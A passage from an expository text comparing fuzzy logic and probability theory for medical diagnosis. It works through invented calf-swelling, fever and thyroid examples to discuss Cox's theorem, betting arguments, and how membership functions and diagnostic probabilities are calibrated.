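The usual rules of probability follow from these conditions, apart from a possible change of scale. Cheeseman concluded that fuzzy set theory, which does not add degrees as probability does, must violate at least one of the conditions.

Cox's theorem needs more assumptions than this list suggests. Cox assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern points out that these two assumptions are not enough, and that the extra ones needed to complete the proof are strong and arguably unnatural. One version requires that a person's degrees of belief come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of three values. A diagnostic program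 with a finite list of diseases and findings cannot meet this requirement.

*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) avoids this gap by proving a similar theorem without the requirement and without assuming anything about how the plausibility of "A and B" breaks down. Its conditions only preserve features that classical logic already has. Defenders of fuzzy logic therefore gain little by objecting to Cox's technical assumptions, although the newer theorem makes it clear that classical logic is the starting point.

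The philosopher John Norton objects in *Not Bayes* that the Dutch book argument and Cox's theorem both build the axioms of probability into their assumptions. The premises of any valid proof already contain its conclusion, so this is a problem only if someone who doubts the conclusion would reject one of the premises for the same reason, and there is such a premise when the statements are vague.

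### Must the swelling be severe or not severe?

Fuzzy logic breaks the last of Cox's conditions if "equivalent" means equivalent in classical logic. Fuzzy logicians rejected the same assumption in Elkan's theorem. This assumption rests on the premise that every statement is either true or false.

The Dutch book argument assumes that every statement is true or false, since this determines how the bets pay out. Lawry credits the mathematician Jeff Paris with observing that a bet always depends on a particular account of truth. If every statement is true or false, avoiding a guaranteed loss requires ordinary probabilities. Under a different account, it requires averages over the outcomes that the account allows, and these may break some of the usual rules of probability. The scoring rule also depends on an account of truth, because it measures the distance from 1 or 0. If "severe" is true of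 the patient's calf to degree 0.6, it is not obvious why the target should be 1 or 0.

*Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams, 2013) describes Patchy, a colour swatch on the borderline between red and orange. Probability theory requires certainty that Patchy is either red or not red. Someone who thinks there is no fact of the matter has a reason to doubt this, and it would be strange to call that person irrational for violating axioms that assume there is one. Similarly, Mark Colyvan argued in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* that the theorem's logical assumptions prevent it from showing that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

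Cheeseman and Lindley treated vagueness as uncertainty about a word's definition, so they could answer that "severe" has a cutoff whose location is uncertain. An ordinary probability can then represent uncertainty about both the size of the calf and the meaning of "severe". This keeps classical logic but requires assuming that "severe" has a sharp boundary.

Lawry accepts that meaning can be uncertain, but also lets a description be borderline as well as true or false. In an invented example, all clinicians agree that the borderline region is centred on 2.5 cm for "severe swelling" and 38.0 °C for "fever", but they disagree about its width. The strictest allow no borderline cases, while the most cautious count everything from 1 to 4 cm and 37.5 to 38.5 °C as borderline. The rest are spread evenly in between, and each clinician is equally cautious about both words.

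Among these clinicians, 20% would call the patient's 2.8 cm swelling "clearly severe" and 80% "borderline". Lawry's degree of truth is the average of the share who find a statement clearly true and the share who do not find it clearly false. Here those shares are 0.2 and 1, so the degree is 0.6. For the patient's temperature of 37.8 °C, 40% would say "clearly no fever" and the rest "borderline", so the degree for fever is the average of 0 and 0.6, or 0.3. The same 40% would find "severe swelling and fever" clearly false and the rest would find it borderline, so its degree is also 0.3, the smaller of the two degrees.

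The ramps and the minimum rule both follow from ordinary probabilities, but only because the statements can be borderline. The minimum rule also fails in general if clinicians disagree about where the middle lies, or if a clinician can be strict about one word and cautious about another.

### The probability of severe swelling

Suppose that nobody has measured the patient's calf yet, and that the clinician expects one of three differences. Zadeh's 1968 definition gives the probability of "severe swelling" as the average degree of membership:

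| Difference between calves | Probability | Degree of "severe swelling" | Probability × degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.8 cm | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 4 cm | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.38 |

The probability that the difference exceeds 3 cm is 0.2, because only the 4 cm case exceeds 3 cm. The 2.8 cm case adds 0 with the cutoff and 0.18 with the ramp.

A Bayesian can get 0.38 without fuzzy sets. Suppose the cutoff for "severe" is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 4 cm. The cutoff has a 60% chance of being 2.8 cm or less, in which case the probability of reaching it is 0.5. Otherwise, the probability is 0.2. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. The fuzzy logician and the Bayesian therefore agree on the number, although the first believes in partial truth and the second in a hidden cutoff.

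Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, remarks that in a way there is nothing fuzzy about Zadeh's definition of the probability of a fuzzy event. The definition takes the ordinary average of a quantity that varies with the calf measurement. Probability theory does not supply the ramp, the membership function that gives this quantity for each measurement.

### "Very likely" and "young"

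In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh (1985) took the lack of gradual set membership in probability theory as a sign that the theory cannot express ordinary knowledge. Zadeh's example was "it is very likely that Mary is young", where both "very likely" and "young" are vague. Zadeh asked how to represent this sentence and then work out the likelihood that Mary is not very young.

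For a calf, the same puzzle is to find how likely "not very severe" swelling is when severe swelling is very likely. Zadeh usually models "very" by squaring the degree. Suppose first that "very likely" means exactly 0.9. A difference that is certainly 3.7 cm fits this, because "severe" then has a degree of 0.9, which gives "very severe" 0.81 and "not very severe" 0.19. A 90% chance of 4 cm and a 10% chance of 1 cm also fits, but makes the probability of "not very severe" 0.10. All other possibilities fall between these two, so the answer is a range from 0.10 to 0.19. If "very likely" is vague, the ends of the range are vague too.

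This does answer a question that many medical sentences raise. But the calculation uses ordinary averages, with fuzzy sets defining the words. It supports the view that the two theories serve different purposes more than the view that one of them is defective.

Laviolette and Seaman (1994), in *The efficacy of fuzzy representations of uncertainty*, attacked five arguments for fuzzy sets. One was that probability is purely objective, so subjective uncertainty needs fuzzy sets. Cheeseman's definition already answers this argument. Another was that a theory of uncertainty should copy how people behave instead of telling them how to reason. A third was that fuzzy set theory contains probability as a special case. They also denied that fuzziness is a separate type of uncertainty and criticized fuzzy methods as needlessly complex.

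Some replies partly agreed with the critics. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Fuzzy sets*, agreed that probability is not a special case of fuzzy set theory, but objected that the critics had relied on debatable papers and overlooked stronger work, such as possibility theory and the derivation of fuzzy "and" and "or" from axioms. George Klir disputed the claim that probability was superior. Wilson (1994), in *Vagueness and Bayesian Probability*, found some of the critics' remarks about Bayesian probability misleading, but also discussed the critics' best point, that it is hard to give membership functions a satisfactory interpretation.

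In 1995, Laviolette and Seaman, with two co-authors, repeated their case to an audience of statisticians, and Zadeh replied that year that probability and fuzzy logic are "complementary rather than competitive". Zadeh (2002), in *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic*, made the bolder claim that probability theory should itself rest on fuzzy logic. Two events are independent if the probability of both equals the product of their probabilities. If these two values differ by a tiny amount, and then by slightly more, when do the events stop being independent? Zadeh concluded that independence is a matter of degree.

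Statisticians can accept this and still keep their definition of independence, because they can report how far tests depart from it. For a clinical index and a D-dimer test, for example, they can compare the thrombosis rate that independence predicts with the actual rate. Whether to call the tests "nearly independent" is then only a question of wording. Zadeh's more modest position has lasted better. Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026), in *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, still argue that probability measures uncertainty about facts and cannot express the imprecision of the concepts that describe them.

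### Bets that pay by degree

The Dutch book argument can still be made without the premise that every statement is true or false, if the bets change too. In Milne's scheme, a £1 bet on a statement pays the statement's degree of truth in pounds. A bet on severe swelling pays nothing for a 1 cm difference, 60p for 2.8 cm and £1 for 4 cm. With the probabilities in the table, the average payout is 38p, which matches Zadeh's probability of 0.38.

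The clinician can still be certain to lose money. Suppose the clinician sells a bet on "severe" for 38p and a bet on "not severe" for 50p. The two bets pay out £1 between them, whatever the degree, so the clinician loses 12p. To avoid a guaranteed loss, the prices have to add up to £1, as they do for crisp statements.

Milne gives a short proof that the usual limits still hold. The gain or loss from a bet on a statement with degree 0.6 is always 0.6 times the result if the statement were fully true plus 0.4 times the result if it were fully false. A bet on one statement therefore loses money at every degree exactly when it loses at both extremes, so the guaranteed losses are the same under the new scheme as in the classical case. Similar reasoning gives the addition rule for any logic in which the degrees of "A and B" and "A or B" have the same sum as the degrees of A and B, as they do under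 the minimum and maximum rules.

The mathematician Daniele Mundici proved the general result for Łukasiewicz logic. *Encoding de Finetti's coherence within Lukasiewicz logic and MV-algebras* (2023) presents it alongside de Finetti's original theorem, which says that prices for crisp events avoid a guaranteed loss exactly when some probability distribution agrees with them. Mundici's version replaces the probability distribution with a "state", which assigns 1 to every statement that is always fully true. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds the degrees of two statements. When those degrees can never add up to more than 1, the state assigns the "or" the sum of the numbers it assigns to the two statements. On crisp statements, a state is an ordinary probability. According to *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, de Finetti's theorem is "remarkably robust" to changes in the logic of events.

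The disputed premise determines whether 12p is a fair price for a bet on "the swelling is severe and not severe". Under the minimum rule, this statement is true to degree 0.4 for a 2.8 cm difference and 0 for the other two. The 2.8 cm difference has probability 0.3, so the average degree is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The price is fair if the bet pays in proportion to the degree of truth, up to £1, but the buyer is certain to lose the 12p if it pays only when the statement is fully true. Lindley's argument therefore cannot rule out this price without first ruling out partial truth.

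Defenders of probability can reasonably reply that both sides must agree on the ramp before anyone can pay out 60p. Once they agree, the bet is a contract on a length that pays (difference − 1) ÷ 3 pounds for differences from 1 to 4 cm. An ordinary Bayesian can price that contract without any opinion about truth.

Paying in proportion to the degree of truth is also a choice, and Milne defends it only as the most straightforward one. If the bets paid the square of the degree, the price for severe swelling would be 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.31. Milne objects that a statement certain to have degree 0.6 would then have a probability of 0.36. This is a reason to prefer proportional payment, but it already assumes that a vague statement's probability should match its degree of truth when nothing is uncertain.

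Milne's argument also supports Zadeh's formula for conditional probability, which multiplies the degrees of the two statements. If the clinician learns only that the swelling is "severe", the probability of a 4 cm difference rises from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ 0.38 = 0.53. Bayes' theorem gives the same result when the degrees are used as likelihoods. Other definitions of "and", including the minimum, give conditional values that violate the probability axioms.

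### Belief as expected truth

The philosopher Nicholas Smith treats the 0.38 as a degree of belief. On this account, a person's degree of belief in any statement is its expected degree of truth, averaged over the situations the person considers possible. If the statement is crisp, this average is an ordinary probability. If the facts are known and only the word is vague, the degree of belief equals the degree of truth, so a clinician who has measured 2.8 cm should believe "the swelling is severe" to degree 0.6.

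Smith wants a single number mainly because people act on their beliefs. Someone who thinks Fido the dog may be dangerous cannot both back away slowly and run. The strength of their tendency to act must therefore combine all their doubts about Fido, whether about the dog's behaviour or the meaning of "dangerous".

Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, objects that Smith's account leaves no room for differences of judgement. Two clinicians who know that the difference is 2.8 cm may lean towards "severe" to different extents, but in Smith's formula the degree of truth depends on the calf, not the clinician, so both get a degree of belief of 0.6. In the crisp case, people with different evidence can weight the possibilities differently. Here the measurement is known and only one possibility remains, so the clinicians' degrees of belief cannot differ. One could repair the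 formula by using each clinician's own estimate of the degree of truth, but then it would no longer explain where the estimates come from.

Keefe also doubts that one action requires one strength of tendency, since the same tendency can appear in many different actions. The average does lose information. A difference known to be 2.14 cm has a degree of 0.38, the same as the mixture of 1, 2.8 and 4 cm in the table. In the first case the clinician knows that the swelling is moderate, while in the second there is a one-in-five chance that it is as severe as the scale allows.

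### Which number does a treatment need?

A treatment for the swelling itself is a better test than a decision about anticoagulant drugs, which depends on the probability of a clot and uses the swelling only as evidence. Suppose a compression stocking would reduce the swelling, with a benefit that depends on the difference between the calves, and that its discomfort outweighs any benefit below 2 points. The table compares three invented benefit curves for the uncertain patient and for a patient whose difference is known to be 2.14 cm. On Smith's account, the degree of belief in "severe swelling" is 0.38 for both patients.

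| Benefit in points | Average benefit, uncertain patient | Benefit at 2.14 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × degree of "severe swelling" | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| (Difference − 1)², in cm | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 9 if the difference exceeds 3 cm, otherwise 0 | 1.8 | 0 |

If the benefit rises in step with the ramp, the clinician needs only the 0.38, and both patients should get the stocking. If the benefit jumps at 3 cm, the clinician needs the 0.2, and neither patient should get it. If the benefit follows the squared curve, which gives severe swelling disproportionate weight, neither number is enough. The clinician then needs the probability of each difference and the benefit at each difference, and the stocking is worthwhile only for the patient whose difference is uncertain.

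Once the benefit curve is known, all three decisions can be made without the word "severe", so the word is unnecessary by Cheeseman's test. A smooth curve also removes the jump at the cutoff that made fuzzy sets attractive. This is a strong argument that probability theory is sufficient in medicine, where doctors usually describe a calf in order to decide what to do about it.

The benefit curve is the weakest part of the probabilistic approach, because a clinician may know that stockings help when the swelling is severe without being able to say how much they help at 2.8 cm. Kreinovich, in *Probabilistic Interpretation of non-probabilistic approaches to uncertainty*, gives a similar example from driving. An expert can say that a driver should brake slightly if a close car in front slows a little, but most people cannot say for how long and with what force. Zadeh's method turns such words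 into a usable curve. Used this way, the ramp for "severe swelling" is a rough estimate of the benefit curve, and a clinical trial could replace that estimate.

Kreinovich takes a middle position in the dispute. To find an expert's probability for an event, one can offer a choice between $100 if the event happens and $100 with a known probability *p*, then adjust *p* until the expert has no preference. Anyone who chooses consistently has such a number for every event. Kreinovich therefore sees fuzzy methods as fast ways of approximating probability when some numbers are missing, not as an alternative to it. An expert cannot judge all of the roughly one billion combinations of 30 statements, so a rule is needed to estimate the probability of "A and B" from those of A and B. MYCIN's designers found that their rule did not suit geophysics, so each field needs a rule fitted to its own data. This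 argument justifies truth-functional rules as estimates for crisp events, but it is weaker for vague ones, because nobody could say whether to pay the $100 if the event was "severe swelling" and the difference turned out to be 2.8 cm.

### A tree with fuzzy branches

Some researchers use both theories in one program. *Assisting Clinical Practice with Fuzzy Probabilistic Decision Trees* (Ambags, Capitoli and colleagues, 2023) describes one built to judge whether a thyroid lump is malignant. A probabilistic tree splits past patients into smaller and smaller groups by features such as biopsy class, sex and age. It estimates a new patient's probability of malignancy as the share of malignant lumps in the matching group. The researchers replaced two of the ordinary tree's cutoffs, age 50 and a nodule size of 20 mm, with the fuzzy splits "over 50" and "large nodule".

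They illustrate the method with an invented woman of 48 with an 18 mm nodule. The ordinary tree puts her in the younger group with a small nodule, where no past lump was malignant, so her probability of cancer is 0. In the fuzzy tree, she is "over 50" to degree 0.8 and her nodule is "large" to degree 0.8. She therefore belongs partly to four groups, with weights that multiply the degrees:

- Over 50 with a large nodule: weight 0.64, half of the lumps malignant.
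- One of the two mixed groups: weight 0.16, two thirds malignant.
- The other two groups: weight 0.20 in total, none malignant.

The result is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.667 = 0.427. The paper calls this the probability of a benign nodule, but the calculation sums the malignant shares, so 0.427 is the probability of cancer.

Much of the change from 0 to 43% comes from the fuzzy sets moving the boundary down, not from making it gradual. They count a woman two years below the cutoff as mostly past it. If the ramps had been centred on the old cutoffs and had given her 0.4 on both, the same calculation would have produced 24%. The shares are also uncertain, because the full tree divides 401 nodules into so many groups that each has 2.5 on average.

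It is also unclear whether 0.427 is a probability of cancer. The woman's age is known, so 0.8 is not the probability that she is over 50. The weights smooth the estimate by including data from neighbouring groups, which the patient may resemble. That is sensible with so few cases per group, but standard statistical methods can do this too. Logistic regression, for example, fits a smooth curve for the probability of disease directly to the measured age and size.

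Ambags and colleagues compared the two. For thyroid nodules, all the methods were within about one percentage point of each other in accuracy, and the fuzzy tree found 83.2% of the cancers against 82.7% for logistic regression. With so few cancers in the data, that difference means nothing. A second test, on 2,599 patients with chronic kidney disease, separated the methods more clearly. The task was to predict who would reach the final stage of the disease within two years:

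| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 76.9% | 56.7% | 84.1% |
| Fuzzy tree | 77.2% | 62.2% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 82.7% | 52.2% | 93.5% |

The fuzzy splits improved the tree, mostly by finding more of the patients who got worse. Ambags and colleagues consider this the more useful quality in medicine, and they are right that a missed case can do more harm than a false alarm. But every method counted a patient as positive at a probability of 0.5 or more. Logistic regression would also find more of these patients at a lower threshold, though its specificity would fall below 93.5%. The table therefore does not show that the fuzzy tree is better at finding them.

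## How is a membership function calibrated?

The fuzzy tree for thyroid nodules gave a 48-year-old woman a 43% probability of cancer, but it would have given her 24% if its designers had centred the ramps on the old cutoffs. The results of a fuzzy program can therefore depend heavily on where its designers put the ends of a ramp. The ramp for "severe swelling", from 1 to 4 cm, is invented, and with different ends the patient's 2.8 cm swelling would have had a degree other than 0.6.

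A membership degree of 0.6 in "severe" can be wrong only if it estimates something, such as the share of clinicians who would use the word, because no scan can settle whether the number is right. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, call the question of how to measure membership "hardly meaningful" until the degrees have an interpretation. Bilgiç and Türksen add in their review, *Measurement of Membership Functions*, that each interpretation needs its own way of collecting the numbers.

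### Asking clinicians

In a poll, each clinician answers yes or no to the question "Is this swelling severe?", and the degree is the share who say yes. Suppose ten clinicians examine five patients, and only the researcher knows the measurements:

| Difference between calves | Votes for "severe" | Degree from the poll | Degree on the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 cm | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 cm | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
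| 2.8 cm | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 4.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a curve. A difference of 3 cm is two sevenths of the way from 2.8 to 3.5 cm, so its degree is 0.6 + 0.3 × 2/7 = 0.69.

The poll's 0.6 is subject to sampling error. If the ten are a random sample of a hospital's clinicians, six votes out of ten are compatible with a true share from about 0.31 to 0.83. Sixty votes out of 100 would narrow the range to between 0.50 and 0.69.

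In direct rating, each clinician rates how well the word fits, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay (1999), in *Methods for the Construction of Membership Functions*, explain that vagueness is interpreted as disagreement between people in polling and as uncertainty within one person in direct rating. Chow (1993), in *Interpretation and Estimation of Membership Functions*, reports that polls give a narrower borderline region than ratings do, and suspects that the two methods estimate different things.

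Chow assumes that people vote yes when their own degree is at least 0.5, which would produce this difference. Suppose all ten clinicians have the ramp from 1 to 4 cm in mind. They would all rate the 2.8 cm calf 0.6, but they would also all vote yes on it, and the poll's curve would jump from 0 to 1 at 2.5 cm. The patient's degree would be 0.6 by one method and 1 by the other, even though the clinicians had not changed their minds.

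In interval estimation, people give the whole range that a word covers. Chow describes a survey in which 129 people each gave the range of ages they would call "young" for a man. The membership degree of each age was the share of ranges that included it. This takes fewer questions than asking about each age separately, but the degree is still a share of votes.

In pairwise comparison, a clinician looks at two calves and judges which is the better example of severe swelling, and by how much. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay consider the method easy for people who know nothing about fuzzy sets. It takes many questions, since 5 calves make 10 pairs and 20 make 190. The answers can also conflict. If a clinician judges calf A twice as severe as B, and B twice as severe as C, but A only three times as severe as C, no set of membership degrees fits all three answers. Such conflicts are useful to a researcher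 because they show that the clinician's judgements don't support a numerical scale.

### Order and distance

Sancho-Royo and Verdegay give two conditions that a rater's judgements must meet to justify a membership function. The rater must be able to compare any two calves by how severely swollen they are. The rater must also be consistent, so that if they judge A at least as severely swollen as B, and B at least as severely swollen as C, they judge A at least as severely swollen as C. Researchers can test both conditions. If they hold, some membership function matches the rater's ordering, but so does any other function that keeps the calves in the same order. For example, squaring every degree would turn the patient's 0.6 into 0.36 and leave the order unchanged.

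To determine more than the order, raters must also compare differences in severity, such as whether severity increases more from 2 to 2.8 cm than from 2.8 to 3.5 cm. If these comparisons are also consistent, they determine the curve except for its zero point and unit.

This matters for a program that compares degrees for different words. CADIAG-2 takes the smaller of the patient's two degrees, 0.3 for fever and 0.6 for severe swelling. If the swelling degrees record only an order, a designer could just as well cube them, since cubing preserves the order. The degree for swelling would then be 0.22, and the minimum would come from the swelling instead of the fever. The minimum rule therefore needs a common scale for both words. Shares of votes provide one, but separate rankings of calves and temperatures do not.

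### Percentiles and cutoffs

A designer can also set the ramp without asking people what the word means. For example, the ramp can start at the average for a reference population and end at a value that few of its members exceed.

If the reference population is people without a clot, the ramp could end at the value that only 2.5% of them exceed. With the invented calf measurements that illustrated Bayes' theorem (mean 1 cm, standard deviation 1.5 cm), the ramp runs from 1 to 3.9 cm and the patient's membership is 0.61. With Biesheuvel and colleagues' measurements of real patients without a thrombosis (mean 2.1 cm, standard deviation 1.6 cm), the ramp runs from 2.1 to 5.2 cm and the patient's membership is 0.22. The percentile is a fact about a population, but somebody has to choose the population and decide that 2.5% marks full severity.

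A guideline cutoff can set the middle of the ramp but not its width, because the cutoff is a single value. If a designer gives 3 cm a degree of 0.5, a ramp from 2.5 to 3.5 cm gives the patient 0.3, and a ramp from 1.5 to 4.5 cm gives 0.43. Published endpoints may also be only illustrations, as are Vetterlein and Zamansky's limits of 38.5 and 39.5 °C for "high fever".

### How well do clinicians agree?

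Clinicians can settle a disagreement about the size of a calf with a tape measure, but they grade many signs without an instrument. For example, they usually grade pitting oedema from 1+ to 4+ by the dent a thumb leaves in swollen skin. A common measure of agreement on such grades is kappa, which is 1 if observers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

In the ten-clinician poll, two randomly chosen clinicians agree about a calf 76% of the time on average. Since 56% of all the votes were for "severe", chance alone would produce 51% agreement. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.76 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or about 0.5. For only the three calves in the middle of the table, the same votes would give a kappa of 0.17. Kappa therefore depends on how many borderline cases a study includes, much as the physiotherapists'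 coefficient of 0.98 depended on how much the legs varied.

One clinician may also answer differently on another day. In a dairy farming study, *Determination of Fuzzy Membership Functions for Milk Yield*, Lacroix, Tietnessen and Wade (1998) interviewed two experts about words for milk production. The experts' curves differed considerably, especially for the words at the extremes. They also differed from the curves the same experts had given before the project. A curve from a single expert in a single session may therefore reflect a judgement that the expert would later change.

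### Twelve physicians and the Murray score

A study of the Murray score combined several of these steps. Doctors use the score to grade lung injury. It averages four equally weighted items, each with cutoffs: how well oxygen passes into the blood, how easily the lungs stretch, how much pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of a breath, and how many quarters of the chest X-ray look solid.

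D'Negri and De Vito (2010), in *Making it possible to measure knowledge, experience and intuition*, surveyed the twelve attending physicians of an intensive care unit in Buenos Aires. Each physician divided the scale for each of the first three items into three ranges, such as "severe", "moderate" and "normal", with no gaps or overlaps. A value's degree of membership in a range was the share of physicians who placed it there. For an oxygen ratio of 150, 7 of the 12 chose "severe", which gives a degree of 0.58. Only 31 of the 66 pairs of physicians agree on whether 150 is severe. The researchers then fitted smooth curves to the points, using the best-fitting shape available in their software.

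A second questionnaire described 107 combinations, such as a normal oxygen ratio, normal stretch, moderate pressure and one solid quarter on the X-ray. For each combination, the physicians ticked "no injury", "mild", "moderate" or "ARDS" (acute respiratory distress syndrome, the most severe grade). Each diagnosis ticked for a combination became a rule, weighted by the share of physicians who chose it. This produced 222 rules, or about two different diagnoses per combination. The physicians all read the same words, so agreeing on what "severe" means would not have removed this disagreement.

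D'Negri and De Vito ran the resulting system on 18,013 hypothetical cases and compared its grades with those from Murray's equation:

| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Same grade | 45% |
| System one grade higher | 51% |
| System one grade lower | Under 3% |
| Two grades apart | Under 1% |

The system agreed with 96.5% of the equation's ARDS grades but with only 11.6% of its mild grades, most of which it graded as moderate. Kappa was 0.16 across all four grades and 0.43 for ARDS against everything else. The physicians had given more weight than Murray to poor oxygen transfer and to the X-ray. D'Negri and De Vito suggest that the physicians had been influenced by a later consensus definition of ARDS, which stresses oxygen transfer.

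These kappas compare a program with an equation, so they do not measure how well the physicians agreed with one another. The 45% also depends on the choice of cases. The researchers combined the middle of each of Murray's bands with values on either side of each cutoff, and counted each combination once, however rare it is in patients. The study had no patients or outcomes, so it cannot show whether the physicians or the equation graded lung injury better, although the paper describes the system's higher grades as overestimates. The study does show that a team can turn its use of words into curves and rules without first agreeing on cutoffs, which is a more modest result than the paper's claim to have measured "knowledge, experience and intuition".

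### Tuning a curve against outcomes

Designers can also fit the curve to patients' outcomes. Adaptive neuro-fuzzy systems do this, and the best known is ANFIS, which the engineer Jyh-Shing Roger Jang introduced in 1993. In such a system, the ends of a ramp are adjustable numbers, like the weights in a neural network. The system makes a prediction for a patient whose outcome is known, calculates the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it.

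Take two invented rules. If the swelling is severe, the predicted chance of a clot is 0.5, and if it is not severe, the predicted chance is 0.1. The system averages the two, using the degrees as weights. One step of tuning for the patient with the 2.8 cm difference then goes as follows:

- The prediction is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.
- The scan shows a clot, so the target is 1 and the error is 0.66.
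- Near 4 cm, each extra centimetre on the ramp's upper end lowers the patient's degree at a rate of 1.8 ÷ 3² = 0.2, and so lowers the prediction at a rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.
- The squared error therefore rises at a rate of 2 × 0.66 × 0.08 = 0.106 per centimetre.
- With a step size of 1, the system moves the upper end down by that amount, from 4 to 3.89 cm.

The patient's swelling is now severe to degree 0.62, and the predicted probability of a clot has risen to 0.35. If the scan had shown no clot, the upper end would have moved up to 4.05 cm instead. Over many patients with the same measurement, the upward and downward moves cancel out when 34% have a clot, because the prediction then matches the frequency.

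In real patients the frequency is lower. Normal curves fitted to Biesheuvel and colleagues' measurements give a clot in about 22% of patients with a 2.8 cm difference and 32% of those with a 4 cm difference. If the system can adjust only the upper end of the ramp, that end settles near 6 cm. The patient's 2.8 cm difference is then severe to degree 0.36, and a 4.5 cm difference, which all ten clinicians in the poll called severe, is severe to degree 0.7. The tuned curve predicts clots better than the old one, but it no longer matches how clinicians use the word "severe".

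The designer could have kept the original ramp and lowered the first rule's 0.5 to 0.34. This would give the same predictions for every difference up to 4 cm, so outcomes in those patients cannot show which curve is right. A designer who wants the rules to stay readable can therefore leave the curve as clinicians set it and tune only the predicted chances. ANFIS normally adjusts both the curve and the chances.

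D'Negri and De Vito's study shows how far tuning can move a curve. They trained a neuro-fuzzy system to reproduce Murray's equation, giving each item as many categories as it had in the physicians' system. The trained system matched the equation in 86% of cases, but its curves were strikingly symmetrical, unlike the physicians' curves. They attribute the symmetry to the equation, which is linear and weights every item equally. The trained curve for "severe" would therefore be the same whatever physicians meant by the word.

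d'Acierno, Esposito and De Pietro (2013), in *An extensible six-step methodology to automatically generate fuzzy DSSs for diagnostic applications*, optimise membership functions on data about breast masses, and they warn that rules learned from data are not always interpretable. They cite three requirements for an interpretable system: people can recognise each fuzzy set as a word, there are as few rules as possible, and no rule uses every variable. *On Elicitation of Membership Functions* (2002) argues that any method of estimating a membership function should reconcile the meaning of the fuzzy set with the data, and proposes starting with a rough range for the word and then calculating the details.

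### Infants and older patients

The same temperature can be a fever to different degrees in different patients. Older people often have a lower normal temperature, so a designer might define fever by the rise above a person's usual temperature, with membership increasing from 0 at a rise of 0.5 °C to 1 at a rise of 1.5 °C. For someone who is usually at 37.0 °C, this gives the same ramp as before, and 37.8 °C is a fever to degree 0.3. For an 85-year-old who is usually at 36.2 °C, the ramp runs from 36.7 to 37.7 °C, and 37.8 °C is fully a fever.

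Doctors treat 38 °C in a two-month-old baby as a possible sign of serious infection, but they may still not call it a high fever. On Vetterlein and Zamansky's limits, its degree of "high fever" is 0. Moving the curve down for infants would make the program respond, but it would also change the meaning of "high fever" to "worrying". A separate rule for young babies is cleaner. A designer can get help choosing between the two by polling clinicians with the patient's age shown next to the temperature. If their votes for "high fever" change, the meaning of the term depends on age, but if only their decisions change, the rules should depend on age.

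### Curves with their own uncertainty

Different experts usually give different membership curves for the same word, even when they agree on the rules that contain it. *When Should We Switch from Interval Valued Fuzzy to Full Type 2* (2020) gives this disagreement as the reason to go beyond a single degree for each measurement. An interval-valued fuzzy set gives each measurement a range of degrees. In a full type-2 fuzzy set, the degree is itself fuzzy, so some degrees in the range count more than others.

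Suppose one expert's ramp for "severe swelling" runs from 1 to 4 cm and another's runs from 2 to 4.5 cm. The patient's degree is 0.6 on the first ramp and 0.32 on the second, so the interval-valued set gives 0.32 to 0.6. Taking the minimum with the swelling rule's strength of 0.4, as CADIAG-2 does, would give a range of 0.32 to 0.4 for thrombosis. The clinician can see from this range that the experts' disagreement hardly affects the result, which a single number would not show.

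The range makes sense when each expert supplies a whole curve. It makes less sense for a poll, where the degree of 0.6 already expresses the disagreement between clinicians, so a range for the same disagreement would count it twice. The range of 0.31 to 0.83 is appropriate for the poll's sampling error. Type-2 sets also need more calibration than ordinary ones, because somebody has to justify both ends of every range and, in a full type-2 set, the weights on the values between them.

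### Tests and conventions

A hospital can test a polled curve by polling other clinicians. If the curve gives 0.6 at 2.8 cm and only 12 of 40 new clinicians call that much calf swelling severe, the curve is wrong for that group. A weaker test, used for ratings, is whether the same people give similar answers a month later. Checking pairwise comparisons for consistency tests whether the numbers convey more than a ranking. A hospital can test a tuned curve on new patients, but only together with the rules that use it, because different curves can produce the same predictions.

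Other steps in calibration are conventions. No evidence can show that a degree should be a share of votes instead of an average rating, or that emergency doctors' votes should count and physiotherapists' should not. The reference population, the percentile that counts as fully severe and the width of a ramp around a guideline's cutoff are also choices. A designer can defend them as convenient or useful, and a hospital can change them without finding a mistake. Later users can check the patient's 0.6 only if the program's documentation states how its designers obtained it, for instance from the votes of ten clinicians who examined the legs without seeing the measurements.

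## How is a diagnostic probability calibrated?

Ultrasound scans of many patients can show whether a program is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities of thrombosis match the observed frequencies. With the invented curves for calf size, the patient with the 2.8 cm difference and four days of bed rest had a probability of 0.45. If a well-calibrated program gives that probability to many patients, about 45% of them should have a clot.

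### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a program ranks patients with the disease above patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The 69% that Biesheuvel and colleagues measured for calf differences is an AUC of 0.69.

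A program can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, though no patient would then seem to need treatment.

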